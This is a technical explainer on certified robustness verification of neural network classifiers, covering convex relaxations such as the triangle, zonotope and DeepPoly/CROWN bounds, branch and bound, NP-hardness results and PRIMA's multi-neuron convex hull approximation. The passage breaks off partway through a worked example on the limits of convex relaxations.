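# Why certified robustness methods scale poorly to large networks: the precision and cost of convex hull approximation

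## What a robustness verifier computes, and what precision and cost mean

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a neural network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Image classifiers that do well on ordinary test images often fail on copies altered so slightly that a person would not notice. These copies are called adversarial examples, and programs that search for them are called attacks. When an attack finds nothing, a stronger attack might still succeed. A robustness verifier tries to prove, for one input at a time, that no adversarial example exists within the allowed distance.

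A verifier cannot check inputs one by one because there are too many. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so allowing even two values per pixel gives 2⁷⁸⁴ images (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*). Verifiers therefore work with whole sets of inputs. The exact set of outputs is usually non-convex and complicated, so most verifiers replace it with a simpler convex set that contains it. A closer fit lets a verifier prove more but takes more computation. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) proposes a compromise in which the verifier fits convex sets to small groups of neurons at a time. According to the paper, earlier deterministic verifiers either did not scale to realistic networks or were too imprecise on them.

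### The property and its proof

Take a classifier f that computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Let x be an input of class t that the network classifies correctly, and let ε, the perturbation radius, be the largest change allowed to each input value. The allowed inputs x′ then form a box B around x. For every other class i, define the margin

m_i(x′) = f_t(x′) − f_i(x′).

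The network is robust at x if the minimum of m_i over B is positive for every i. Salman, Yang and colleagues pose the problem this way in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), and note that finding the minimum exactly is NP-complete for typical networks. A verifier can instead compute a provable lower bound on each minimum. If every bound is positive, the network is robust at x. If any bound is negative, the network may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose.

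A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. For a method that passes sets through a network, the computed output set must contain f(x′) for every x′ in the input set. The verifier must also account for rounding, because networks run in floating-point arithmetic and a proof about exact real numbers does not automatically cover them.

A verifier is complete if it decides every case given enough time, while an incomplete one may answer "unknown". In practice, time limits blur this distinction. The field's annual competition gives zero points for either answering "unknown" or running out of time, 10 for a correct answer and −150 for a wrong one (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

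### Where the error enters: the triangle relaxation

Most layers apply two operations in turn. The first is an affine map, v = Wx + b, where x holds the previous values. If a list of linear inequalities describes the possible x, a verifier can append the equations v = Wx + b to the list. The longer list describes exactly the possible pairs (x, v), so this step loses no precision.

The second operation is the activation, in this case the ReLU, y = max(v, 0). The verifier knows an interval [l, u] that contains v. The ReLU returns its input unchanged if l ≥ 0 and returns zero if u ≤ 0. Both cases are linear and again cause no error. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable. Its graph then has two line segments, from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (u, u), and no set of linear constraints can describe both exactly because they meet at an angle.

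The tightest convex set containing the two segments is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its sides give three inequalities:

- y ≥ 0, from the side between (l, 0) and (0, 0);
- y ≥ v, from the side between (0, 0) and (u, u);
- y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), from the side between (l, 0) and (u, u), which rises by u over a width of u − l.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used these constraints in an early verifier called Planet. The error is largest at v = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows anything up to −lu/(u − l). With l = −2 and u = 2, this is 1. Narrower intervals shrink the triangle, and it disappears when the interval no longer straddles zero, so verifiers do so much work to tighten l and u before computing the final margin.

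### Boxes, zonotopes, linear bounds and linear programs

Methods differ in how much of the triangle they keep, and in how much they remember about the relations between neurons.

**Boxes** need the least computation. Interval bound propagation, which uses them, stores only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. An affine layer with weights W and bias b maps an input box with centre μ and half-width r to a box with centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then applies max(·, 0) to both ends of each interval. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, estimate that this takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes. A box does not record relations between neurons, so it loses precision even at affine layers, unlike general linear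 constraints.

**Zonotopes** keep some of those relations. A zonotope writes each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise terms, each ranging over [−1, 1]. Two neurons that depend on the same pixel share a term, and the shared part can cancel when a later layer subtracts one neuron from the other. Zonotopes handle affine layers exactly. An unstable ReLU adds a new noise term, and this form requires its upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, u/(u − l). *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, a verifier that uses zonotopes and is sound for floating-point arithmetic.

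**DeepPoly and CROWN** don't require the upper and lower lines to have equal slopes. They keep the triangle's upper side and one lower line, y ≥ λv, where λ is 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area. Two research groups published the idea separately, and *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) describes the results as mathematically identical. To bound a neuron, the verifier writes it as a linear expression in the previous layer's neurons and substitutes their bounds, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. It can then compute the expression's minimum over the input box with a closed-form formula.

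Keeping both lower sides of the triangle would make this procedure impractical because, as Singh and colleagues explain, an expression with p positive coefficients would have 2ᵖ possible lower bounds after a single substitution. With one line per side, bounding one neuron takes on the order of n²L operations for L layers of n neurons, and bounding all nL neurons takes on the order of n³L². *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) measured the benefit of letting the upper and lower lines have different slopes. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN certified an average radius of 0.00997 in 3.6 seconds per image on one processor core. Fast-Lin, which uses equal slopes, certified 0.00823 in 1.5 seconds.

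A later refinement, α-CROWN, lets λ take any value between 0 and 1 and tunes it for each neuron by gradient ascent. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when each layer's inputs range over a box, the best λ gives a linear bound with no slack. The remaining loss of precision at that layer comes from enclosing its inputs in a box.

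**A linear program over all triangles** minimises the margin subject to all three inequalities for every unstable neuron and the equations of the affine layers. No method that relaxes each neuron separately can give a tighter bound with the same intervals. The long running time comes partly from computing the intervals, because getting the tightest l and u requires solving two more linear programs for each neuron. Salman and colleagues remark that a practical network may need millions of these programs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on small networks, the full linear program ran orders of magnitude slower than CROWN.

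For one unstable neuron with l = −1 and u = 3, the four options look like this:

| Relaxation | Constraints on y | Area | How the verifier gets its bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 ≤ y ≤ 3 | 12 | interval arithmetic |
| Zonotope | 0.75v ≤ y ≤ 0.75v + 0.75 | 3 | matrix operations |
| DeepPoly/CROWN | v ≤ y ≤ 0.75v + 0.75 | 2 | matrix operations, back to the input |
| Triangle | y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ 0.75v + 0.75 | 1.5 | linear programming solver |

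Area is only a rough guide to precision, which depends on how the errors of thousands of neurons combine. Verifiers also still use the shapes that take less computation. In VNN-COMP 2025, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, relied on linear bounds, while CORA and PyRAT used zonotopes.

### How a verifier loses dependence

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how interval arithmetic loses the dependence between variables. Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], and let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Interval arithmetic correctly bounds y₁ and y₂ by [−2, 2] each, then adds the endpoints to bound y₁ + y₂ by [−4, 4]. This bound is too wide because it allows y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 2 together, although the first requires x₂ = 1 and the second requires x₂ = −1. Linear bounds keep y₁ and y₂ as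 expressions in x₁ and x₂, so the sum simplifies to 2x₁, which gives the true range of [−2, 2].

Singh and colleagues illustrate DeepPoly with a network that applies a ReLU to each of y₁ and y₂ and adds the results. Interval bounds give [0, 4]. DeepPoly bounds each ReLU above by 0.5y + 1, adds the two bounds to get x₁ + 2, and gets [0, 3]. The true maximum is 2, because the sum is 2x₁ when both ReLUs are on, and neither this nor the output of a single ReLU can exceed 2. The linear program over both triangles also gives an upper bound of 3, because at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 both y₁ and y₂ equal 1, and each triangle separately allows its ReLU to output 1.5. To reach 2, a verifier needs an inequality that relates the two ReLUs. Multi-neuron relaxations such as PRIMA's supply inequalities of this kind.

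The same network also shows why verifiers bound the margin directly instead of bounding each score separately. After two more layers, the network outputs two scores, which DeepPoly bounds in [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. Subtracting the second range from the first puts the margin in [−1, 5.5], which doesn't prove robustness because it includes negative values. When DeepPoly instead treats the difference as one more neuron and substitutes back to the input, a term common to both scores cancels and the margin is bounded in [1, 4], so the network is robust on the whole input box.

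Such losses of precision compound with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced linear bounds with intervals for some inner neurons in MNIST networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer. The output bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a network labelled as having four layers, and by up to 792 in one with six.

### Branch and bound

When a relaxation is too loose, a verifier can split the problem. It picks an unstable neuron and makes two cases, v ≥ 0 with y = v, and v ≤ 0 with y = 0. The neuron is linear in each case, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation, and the bounds on later neurons often tighten. If both cases yield a positive margin, the property holds. Otherwise, the verifier splits any case that does not yield one again. Once every unstable neuron is fixed, the network is affine and the relaxation is exact, so the method is complete.

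With U unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2ᵁ on–off patterns. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that a verifier that distinguishes them may have to visit on the order of 2ᵁ subproblems in the worst case. Better bounds from relaxation help the search, because each neuron they show to be stable halves the maximum number of patterns. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) connects relaxation and search by giving each unstable ReLU a variable a. Restricting a to 0 or 1 describes the ReLU exactly, while allowing any value from 0 to 1 gives the triangle relaxation. Current verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use linear bounds that are quick to compute inside the search and process many cases at once on graphics processors (GPUs).

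### Measures of precision, cost and size

Precision usually means certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a given ε. The natural comparison is with the empirical upper bound, the share on which an attack finds no error, because no sound verifier can certify more than that. But part of the gap between the two figures may be due to errors the attack missed. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* reports an MNIST network at ε = 0.4 on which projected gradient descent, a standard attack, found errors for 39.2% of inputs, while complete verification showed that the true figure was 49.0%. Measuring an incomplete verifier against the attack would have overstated its shortfall by almost ten percentage points. A few experiments, such as those by Zhang and colleagues, instead report the largest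 radius that a verifier can certify for each input.

Cost consists of running time and memory. Running time, measured in seconds per input, depends on the machine and the time limit, which also affects certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues, for instance, stopped their complete verifier after ten minutes per image, fell back on a linear program, and counted the image as attackable if that failed too. Memory sets a harder limit, because a verifier that runs out of it gives no bound. Vorobyov and Ilyushin bounded a network whose main weight matrix takes up about 4 GB. For a batch of 2,048 inputs, the computation peaked at 26.8 GB, more than the 24 GB on the largest GPU offered to entrants in VNN-COMP 2025.

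Size is the slipperiest of these words. Papers may quote the number of neurons, the number of parameters (weights and biases), the depth or the number of unstable neurons, and each bears on a different cost. Parameters take up memory. Neurons determine how many intervals the verifier must compute, and depth how far errors can build up. Unstable neurons drive the branching. The same mixed-integer study allows a comparison on MNIST at ε = 0.1, with figures averaged over test images:

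| Network | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained with a linear-programming bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
| Small convolutional, same training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| One hidden layer, trained with a semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312 |

The network with the fewest ReLUs took longest to verify. It has more parameters than the small convolutional network (about 398,000 against 166,000, counting from the layer sizes), because convolutional filters reuse the same weights across the image. The two small convolutional networks have the same number of neurons, parameters and layers, yet one took almost forty times as long as the other. Unstable neurons account for much of the variation in time, but not all of it. The first and last networks in the table have about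 the same number of unstable neurons, but the time also depends on how many of the nine wrong classes can be ruled out before the main search begins. Quick bounds ruled out nearly seven on average in the large network and none in the 500-ReLU network.

The count of unstable neurons also differs from the other measures because it depends on more than the network. It varies from input to input, and Chiu and colleagues note that it grows rapidly with the perturbation radius. It depends on the verifier too, which counts a stable neuron as unstable when the interval it computes for that neuron is too wide to prove stability.

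## The cost of exact hulls, and how PRIMA approximates them

The triangle relaxation handles each ReLU separately, so it ignores any dependence between the inputs of different ReLUs. In principle, a verifier could relax a whole layer at once. Suppose a layer has n unstable ReLUs with inputs x₁, …, xₙ and outputs yᵢ = max(xᵢ, 0). Let P be a polytope (the bounded solution set of finitely many linear inequalities) that contains every combination of inputs the layer can receive. The tightest convex relaxation of the layer over P is the convex hull of all pairs (x, y) with x in P. For layers of realistic width, no known method can compute this hull in reasonable time.

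### The hull of a whole layer

A program can store a polytope as a list of corners (vertices) or as a list of inequalities. It can form the convex hull of two polytopes by pooling their vertices, and intersect them by pooling their inequalities. Converting one list into the other is NP-hard in general, in both directions. A verifier can't avoid this conversion, because it builds the layer's hull out of pieces, which is easy with vertices, and then solves a linear program, which has to be written with inequalities.

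The pieces come from the on–off patterns of the ReLUs. Each pattern selects a part of P on which every yᵢ equals either xᵢ or 0, so there are up to 2ⁿ parts, and the hull has to enclose all of them in a space of 2n dimensions. For n_v vertices in d dimensions, the best exact algorithm takes

O(n_v log n_v + n_v^⌊d/2⌋)

operations, a bound that Müller and colleagues take from work by Bernard Chazelle. With d = 2n, the exponent is n. A cleverer algorithm would not help in the worst case, since a hull can have on the order of n_v^⌊d/2⌋ bounding inequalities and merely writing them down takes that long. The number of vertices can also grow exponentially with n. A box in n dimensions has only 2n inequalities but 2ⁿ vertices.

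Computing the exact hull is already impractical for ten ReLUs. If their inputs range over a box, the hull has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 vertices, because each ReLU's triangle has three corners and every combination of corners gives a vertex. The second term of the formula is then about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

The algorithm is unnecessary in this case, though, because the inputs vary independently. The hull of the layer is then the Cartesian product of the ten triangles, with 30 inequalities, and handling the ReLUs separately loses no precision. A joint relaxation can be more precise only if P relates the inputs to one another. How well a verifier captures those relations therefore matters as much as how well it computes hulls.

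### Deciding the property exactly

A verifier could also decide the property exactly instead of relaxing the layer. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for this task would therefore give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

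The proof encodes 3-SAT as a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute "not a" as 1 − a, and "a or b or c" as 1 − max(1 − a − b − c, 0), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1 and 0 if none is. The last layer adds up the clause values, so the output can equal the number of clauses exactly when some assignment satisfies them all.

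A network accepts any real number as an input, including 0.5, so the construction needs a component that forces each input to be a truth value. For a small δ, the expression max(δ − x, 0) + max(x + δ − 1, 0) can do this, because it equals δ if and only if x is 0 or 1.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found a flaw in the original argument at this point. Its way of reading real numbers as truth values let in solutions that match no satisfying assignment. The other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP, also had a gap. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they gave no bound on how many digits that input might need. Sälzer and Lange repaired both halves. To show that the problem is in NP, they guess which linear piece each ReLU is on instead of guessing the input. With the pieces fixed, a linear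 program can be used to find a suitable input, or show that there is none, in polynomial time.

Two of their results show where the hardness comes from. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound, however many inputs and linear neurons the network has. But it stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, or for networks whose weights and biases take only one negative value, zero and one positive value.

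(Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether an input with some forbidden output exists. A robustness proof answers the complementary question, but an algorithm that decides one decides the other.)

The worst case is a poor predictor of how hard a given network is to verify. Katz and colleagues observed that splitting every ReLU into its two cases works only for very small networks. Their verifier, Reluplex, postpones splitting by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It stores each ReLU's input and output as two variables whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function. It corrects these violations step by step and splits a ReLU only occasionally. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) on–off patterns. Reluplex proved several properties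 of these networks, in part because it could ignore many ReLUs during the search.

NP-completeness also does not prove that exponential time is necessary. Researchers used to derive statements of that kind from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time, for n variables and m clauses, is

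(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n),

as Lance Fortnow explained on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, which is the question of P versus NP, remains open.

The refutation removes an argument about verification but does not supply a verification method. According to Computational Complexity, the new algorithm gives no new result for NP problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a network's arithmetic would presumably have the same problem. The algorithm is also impractical for 3-SAT itself. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Stefan Szeider calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. It is therefore safe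 to say that all known complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case.

### Exact hulls of a few neurons at a time

Computing an exact hull is feasible for two or three neurons at a time, but not for a hundred. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues therefore introduced a relaxation called k-ReLU in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019). It divides the neurons of a layer into disjoint groups of k, computes the exact hull of each group, and collects the resulting inequalities. It groups the neurons with the largest triangles together, since that is where the most precision can be regained. The verifier kPoly combines k-ReLU with the linear bounds of DeepPoly.

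Each group needs its own input polytope, ideally the exact projection of P onto the group's k inputs. This projection is the set of all combinations of values that the k inputs can take in P. Computing it is itself slow, so k-ReLU approximates it. For every choice of coefficients a₁, …, a_k from −1, 0 and 1, except all zeros, k-ReLU uses DeepPoly to compute an upper bound on a₁x₁ + … + a_kx_k. This gives 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities, which is 8 for two neurons, 26 for three and 80 for four. The resulting shapes are called octahedra, and in two dimensions they are polygons with at most eight sides, at fixed angles.

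Singh and colleagues prove that the joint relaxation is strictly tighter than separate triangles as soon as one group's input polytope is strictly smaller than the box of its intervals. The small network from the discussion of lost dependence shows the gain. Call its two inputs a and b, each in [−1, 1], so that the ReLUs receive x₁ = a + b and x₂ = a − b. These inputs satisfy |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2, and four of the eight octahedral inequalities state exactly this. Now use the identity max(x, 0) = (x + |x|)/2 for each ReLU and add:

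y₁ + y₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2 ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1.

The exact hull includes this joint inequality, which no pair of triangles implies. Since x₁ + x₂ = 2a ≤ 2, the inequality gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, which is the true maximum, while the triangles gave an upper bound of 3.

The joint inequality also tightens the bound at a later layer. In Singh and colleagues' version of the network, the task is to prove that y₁ + 2y₂ is at most 4. The linear program over both triangles gives an upper bound of 5, so the proof fails. With the joint inequality, y₁ + y₂ is at most 2. Since y₂ is also at most 2, y₁ + 2y₂ is at most 4.

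They also measured the effect on a fully connected MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, at ε = 0.015. The box around the network's possible outputs had a volume of 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with separate triangles, 5.1 × 10⁷ with groups of two, and 3.0 × 10⁵ with groups of three. The box has ten dimensions, one per digit, so smaller reductions in the range of each output multiply into these large reductions in volume. On geometric average, the range of a single output shrank about fivefold with groups of two, and by a further factor of 1.7 with groups of three.

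Computing exact hulls for larger groups was too slow, so k-ReLU instead intersects the hulls of all smaller subsets, such as the ten triples in a set of five neurons. But computing the exact hulls of the triples was still slow, and Müller and colleagues point out that this limited kPoly to a few groups, most of them disjoint. The constraints for these groups don't capture dependencies between neurons that are never grouped together.

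### Overlapping groups

PRIMA keeps the general plan of k-ReLU and its octahedral inputs, but changes the number of groups and how their hulls are computed. Müller and colleagues argue that many small, overlapping groups capture most of the dependence within a layer, so a verifier gains more from adding groups than from enlarging them. This only works if each hull can be computed very quickly, which is why most of their paper is about convex hulls.

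PRIMA groups only unstable neurons, because it encodes stable ones exactly. It sorts the unstable neurons by the size of their single-neuron relaxations and splits the sorted list into sets of n_s neurons. Within each set, it picks groups of k neurons so that no two groups share more than s neurons.

The overlap s has by far the largest effect on the number of groups. A set of 100 neurons contains 161,700 triples. With s = 2, PRIMA could use all of them, because two distinct triples never share more than two neurons. With s = 1, any two neurons may appear together in only one group. There are 4,950 pairs and each triple uses three, so at most 1,650 triples fit. With s = 0, the groups are disjoint and the limit is 33. Müller and colleagues typically use k = 3, n_s = 100 and s = 1 for ReLU networks. PRIMA processed about 360 groups in total for one MNIST image and a network with five layers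 of 100 neurons.

OptC2V, which Müller and colleagues compare with PRIMA, is a multi-neuron verifier that doesn't work with groups. It merges each ReLU with the affine layer before it and relaxes the combined function over a box. It can therefore relate neurons through that one affine layer, but the box discards any dependence that earlier layers created. The octahedra of k-ReLU and PRIMA can retain some of this dependence because their bounds come from substitution all the way back to the input.

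### Split, bound and lift

Given a group's input polytope in k dimensions, PRIMA has to find inequalities in 2k dimensions that hold for all the group's inputs and outputs. It does this with what Müller and colleagues call the Split-Bound-Lift Method. They illustrate it on a group of two ReLUs whose inputs satisfy

|x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ 1.2.

This is the diamond from the previous example with its top cut off, so x₁ lies in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 1.2]. The upper sides of the two triangles are therefore y₁ ≤ 0.5x₁ + 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.375x₂ + 0.75.

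**Splitting.** PRIMA cuts the polytope along x₁ = 0, then cuts each half along x₂ = 0. This produces four regions, or 2ᵏ in general, and both ReLUs are linear on each. Of the two regions with x₁ ≤ 0, the upper one has corners (0, 0), (−2, 0), (−0.8, 1.2) and (0, 1.2), and the lower one is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, −2).

**Bounding and lifting.** PRIMA could now add both outputs and compute one hull in four dimensions. Instead it adds one output at a time. It starts with y₂, which equals x₂ on the upper region and 0 on the lower one. Each region becomes a flat piece in the three-dimensional space of (x₁, x₂, y₂), and the hull of the two pieces has five inequalities:

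- x₁ ≤ 0, y₂ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ x₂;
- y₂ ≤ 0.375x₂ + 0.75, the upper side of the second ReLU's triangle;
- x₁ + x₂ − 2y₂ ≥ −2, which relates the second ReLU's output to the first ReLU's input.

The last of these involves x₁, so no relaxation of the second ReLU alone could contain it. The same procedure for x₁ ≥ 0 gives −x₁ + x₂ − 2y₂ ≥ −2.

PRIMA then adds y₁, which equals 0 on the left half and x₁ on the right half, and computes one more hull, this time in four dimensions. The result has six inequalities. Four are the lower sides of the two triangles (y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x₁, y₂ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ x₂), the fifth is the upper side for y₂, and the sixth is

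x₁ + x₂ − 2y₁ − 2y₂ ≥ −2.

This inequality joins the two halves, since it becomes the inequality for the left half when y₁ = 0 and the one for the right half when y₁ = x₁. The upper side of the first triangle is not in the list because the other inequalities already imply it. The joint relaxation therefore needs only six inequalities, the same number as the two separate triangles.

The sixth inequality, which constrains y₁ and y₂ jointly, tightens the upper bound on their sum. Intervals alone give a bound of 2 + 1.2 = 3.2. The two triangles together with the input polytope give 2.75, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, where the second triangle allows y₂ = 0.75 although the ReLU's true output is 0. The joint inequality gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ 2, which is the true maximum.

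For a group of k neurons, adding outputs one at a time replaces one large hull with 2ᵏ − 1 smaller ones. Three neurons need four hulls in four dimensions, two in five and one in six, whereas the direct approach encloses all eight regions in six dimensions at once. The early hulls have fewer dimensions and usually fewer vertices. PRIMA's approximate hull algorithm is also more precise on them, because it loses precision as the dimension rises.

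PRIMA also covers activations that are not piecewise linear, such as the sigmoid. It splits the sigmoid's input range in two and bounds the curve on each part with one line above and one below. It chooses the split point that minimizes the area between the lines. Because the upper and lower lines differ, each added output doubles the number of vertices. Müller and colleagues found exact hulls infeasible in this setting, even for groups of three.

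### The Partial Double Description Method

PRIMA computes each of these hulls approximately, and the approximation must include every point that the network can reach. Earlier approximate algorithms either violated this requirement or still took exponential time. Müller and colleagues' Partial Double Description Method avoids both problems by moving the computation into the dual space.

The dual of a polytope with the origin in its interior is the set of all points z such that z·x ≤ 1 for every x in the polytope. Each point of the dual therefore represents one inequality that the whole polytope satisfies. For example, the dual of the square with corners (±1, ±1) is the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 1. Each corner of the square corresponds to a side of the diamond. The diamond's corner (1, 0) represents x₁ ≤ 1, the inequality for one side of the square. In general, the vertices of the dual represent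 exactly the inequalities that bound the original polytope.

An inequality holds on the convex hull of two polytopes if and only if it holds on both polytopes. The dual of the hull is therefore the intersection of the two duals, and finding the hull's inequalities means finding the vertices of that intersection. The approximation is sound because every point the algorithm records lies in both duals and so represents a valid inequality. If the algorithm misses a vertex, the relaxation has one fewer inequality and is somewhat larger than the hull, but it always contains the hull.

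The classical double description method finds all the vertices. It starts with one polytope, adds the other's inequalities one at a time, and updates the complete list of vertices after each. Every step can create quadratically many new vertices, and over many steps the list can grow exponentially.

PRIMA's version adds all the inequalities at once. It sorts the first polytope's vertices into those that satisfy every new inequality strictly, those that lie on the boundary, and those that violate at least one. Then it shoots a ray from each vertex in the strict group to each vertex in the violating group, and records the point where the ray first hits a new inequality's boundary. With n vertices there are at most n²/4 rays, so the list grows at most quadratically, and only once. The new list consists of the recorded points and the old vertices that violate no inequality.

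One batch finds every vertex that lies on an edge of the first polytope, but it may miss a vertex where several new inequalities meet in the middle of a face. PRIMA therefore runs a second batch with the roles of the two polytopes swapped and combines the two lists of vertices.

In up to three dimensions, the two batches together include every vertex. A vertex in three dimensions lies on three bounding planes. If all three belong to the same polytope, the vertex was already on that polytope's list. If two belong to one polytope and one to the other, the vertex lies on an edge of the polytope that contributes two planes, so it is in one of the batches. In four dimensions, a vertex can lie on two boundaries from each polytope. It is then on an edge of neither and may be missing from both batches.

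This guarantee applies only to the first lift of a two-neuron group, which takes place in three dimensions. Groups of three, which PRIMA normally uses, start in four dimensions, so the precision of their hulls has to be measured. The evidence is good, but it comes from one image and one network. For the 360 or so groups mentioned above, Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA's sets with the exact hulls in the six-dimensional input–output space. PRIMA's sets were about 5% larger in volume than the exact hulls on average, while those from separate triangles were four times as large as the exact hulls. PRIMA also used far fewer inequalities, 44 per group against 156 for the exact hull, so most of the exact hull's inequalities apparently remove very little volume.

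After the two batches, PRIMA prunes the combined list. For each point it stores which inequalities the point satisfies with equality, and it deletes the point if another point satisfies all of the same ones with equality. This never deletes a genuine vertex. It may delete other points, which can reduce precision if those points stood in for genuine vertices missing from the list. Pruning doesn't affect soundness, because removing a point in the dual only removes an inequality in the primal.

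The pruning dominates the running time. For two polytopes with at most n_v vertices and n_a inequalities each, the worst-case cost of one approximate hull is

O(n_v · n_a⁴ + n_a² log n_a²).

In the dual, the n_a inequalities become points. Ray-shooting can increase the number of points to the order of n_a². There are then on the order of n_a⁴ pairs to compare, and each comparison checks up to n_v entries.

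The dimension no longer appears in the exponent, but this bound covers only one hull. The number of hulls per group (2ᵏ − 1) and the number of input inequalities (3ᵏ − 1) still grow exponentially with k. At a fixed small dimension, the exact algorithm is polynomial too. For groups of three, d is 6 and the exact algorithm's bound is of order n_v³, which doesn't look worse than the approximation's n_v · n_a⁴. The reason to use the approximation at this size is its measured speed. It was roughly 200 times as fast per group on the same network.

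### From the groups to a verdict

PRIMA relaxes a whole layer by combining the inequalities from all of the layer's groups. It does this for every layer and adds the resulting inequalities to the linear program that contains all the triangle relaxations. A solver then minimises each margin subject to the constraints of this larger program.

If a minimum is not positive, PRIMA runs the actual network on the solver's candidate input to check whether it is a real adversarial example. If the candidate is spurious, PRIMA can tighten the relaxation and try again, using methods that need less computation first. It starts with DeepPoly or a GPU version of it, which requires no linear program. It uses the linear program with multi-neuron constraints only for inputs that this first step fails to certify. If an input is still uncertified, PRIMA solves further programs to narrow the intervals of individual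 neurons, recomputes the group constraints from the narrower intervals, and encodes some neurons in the last layers exactly with variables restricted to 0 or 1.

Four settings determine how much precision the multi-neuron constraints add and what they cost:

| Setting | Typical choice for ReLU networks | What a more precise choice adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size k | 3 | inequalities that relate more neurons at once | 2ᵏ regions and 3ᵏ − 1 input bounds per group, hulls in up to 2k dimensions |
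| Set size n_s | 100 | groups that mix neurons with large and small triangles | more groups |
| Overlap s | 1 | more of the possible groups | up to 161,700 triples per 100 neurons at s = 2, against 1,650 at s = 1 |
| Input shape | octahedron | more of the dependence that earlier layers created | more bounds to compute, and more inequalities in every hull |

The input shape limits how much the other three can improve precision. With boxes as inputs, even exact hulls of very large groups would only reproduce the triangles. With octahedra, the precision of the hulls is limited by DeepPoly's bounds, which come from a single-neuron relaxation. Narrowing the neurons' intervals first can therefore make the group constraints more useful.

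The first three settings add running time that the hull algorithm cannot reduce, because every additional group adds inequalities to the final linear program. At 44 inequalities per group, 360 groups contribute about 16,000. Exact hulls would contribute about 56,000, so PRIMA's shorter lists save time both when it computes them and when the solver processes them. Even so, Müller and colleagues report that as networks get larger, the hulls take up a smaller share of the running time and the linear programming solver becomes the bottleneck.

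## Theorems on what convex relaxations cannot prove

With unlimited running time, a verifier could compute exact hulls instead of PRIMA's approximate ones, and relax whole layers instead of groups of three neurons. Its bounds would still not always be exact, meaning equal to the true minimum or maximum of the network's output over the allowed inputs. Relaxing each neuron separately does not guarantee exact bounds even for a network that outputs the larger of two numbers. Relaxing each layer as a whole gives exact bounds for that network, but not for some networks with one more hidden layer.

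### The larger of two numbers

A network can compute the larger of two numbers with a single unstable ReLU:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

If x₁ and x₂ each range over [0, 1], the output never exceeds 1. The ReLU's input v = x₁ − x₂ ranges over [−1, 1], so the upper side of its triangle is y ≤ 0.5v + 0.5. With this constraint, the output can be as large as

x₂ + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 = 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5,

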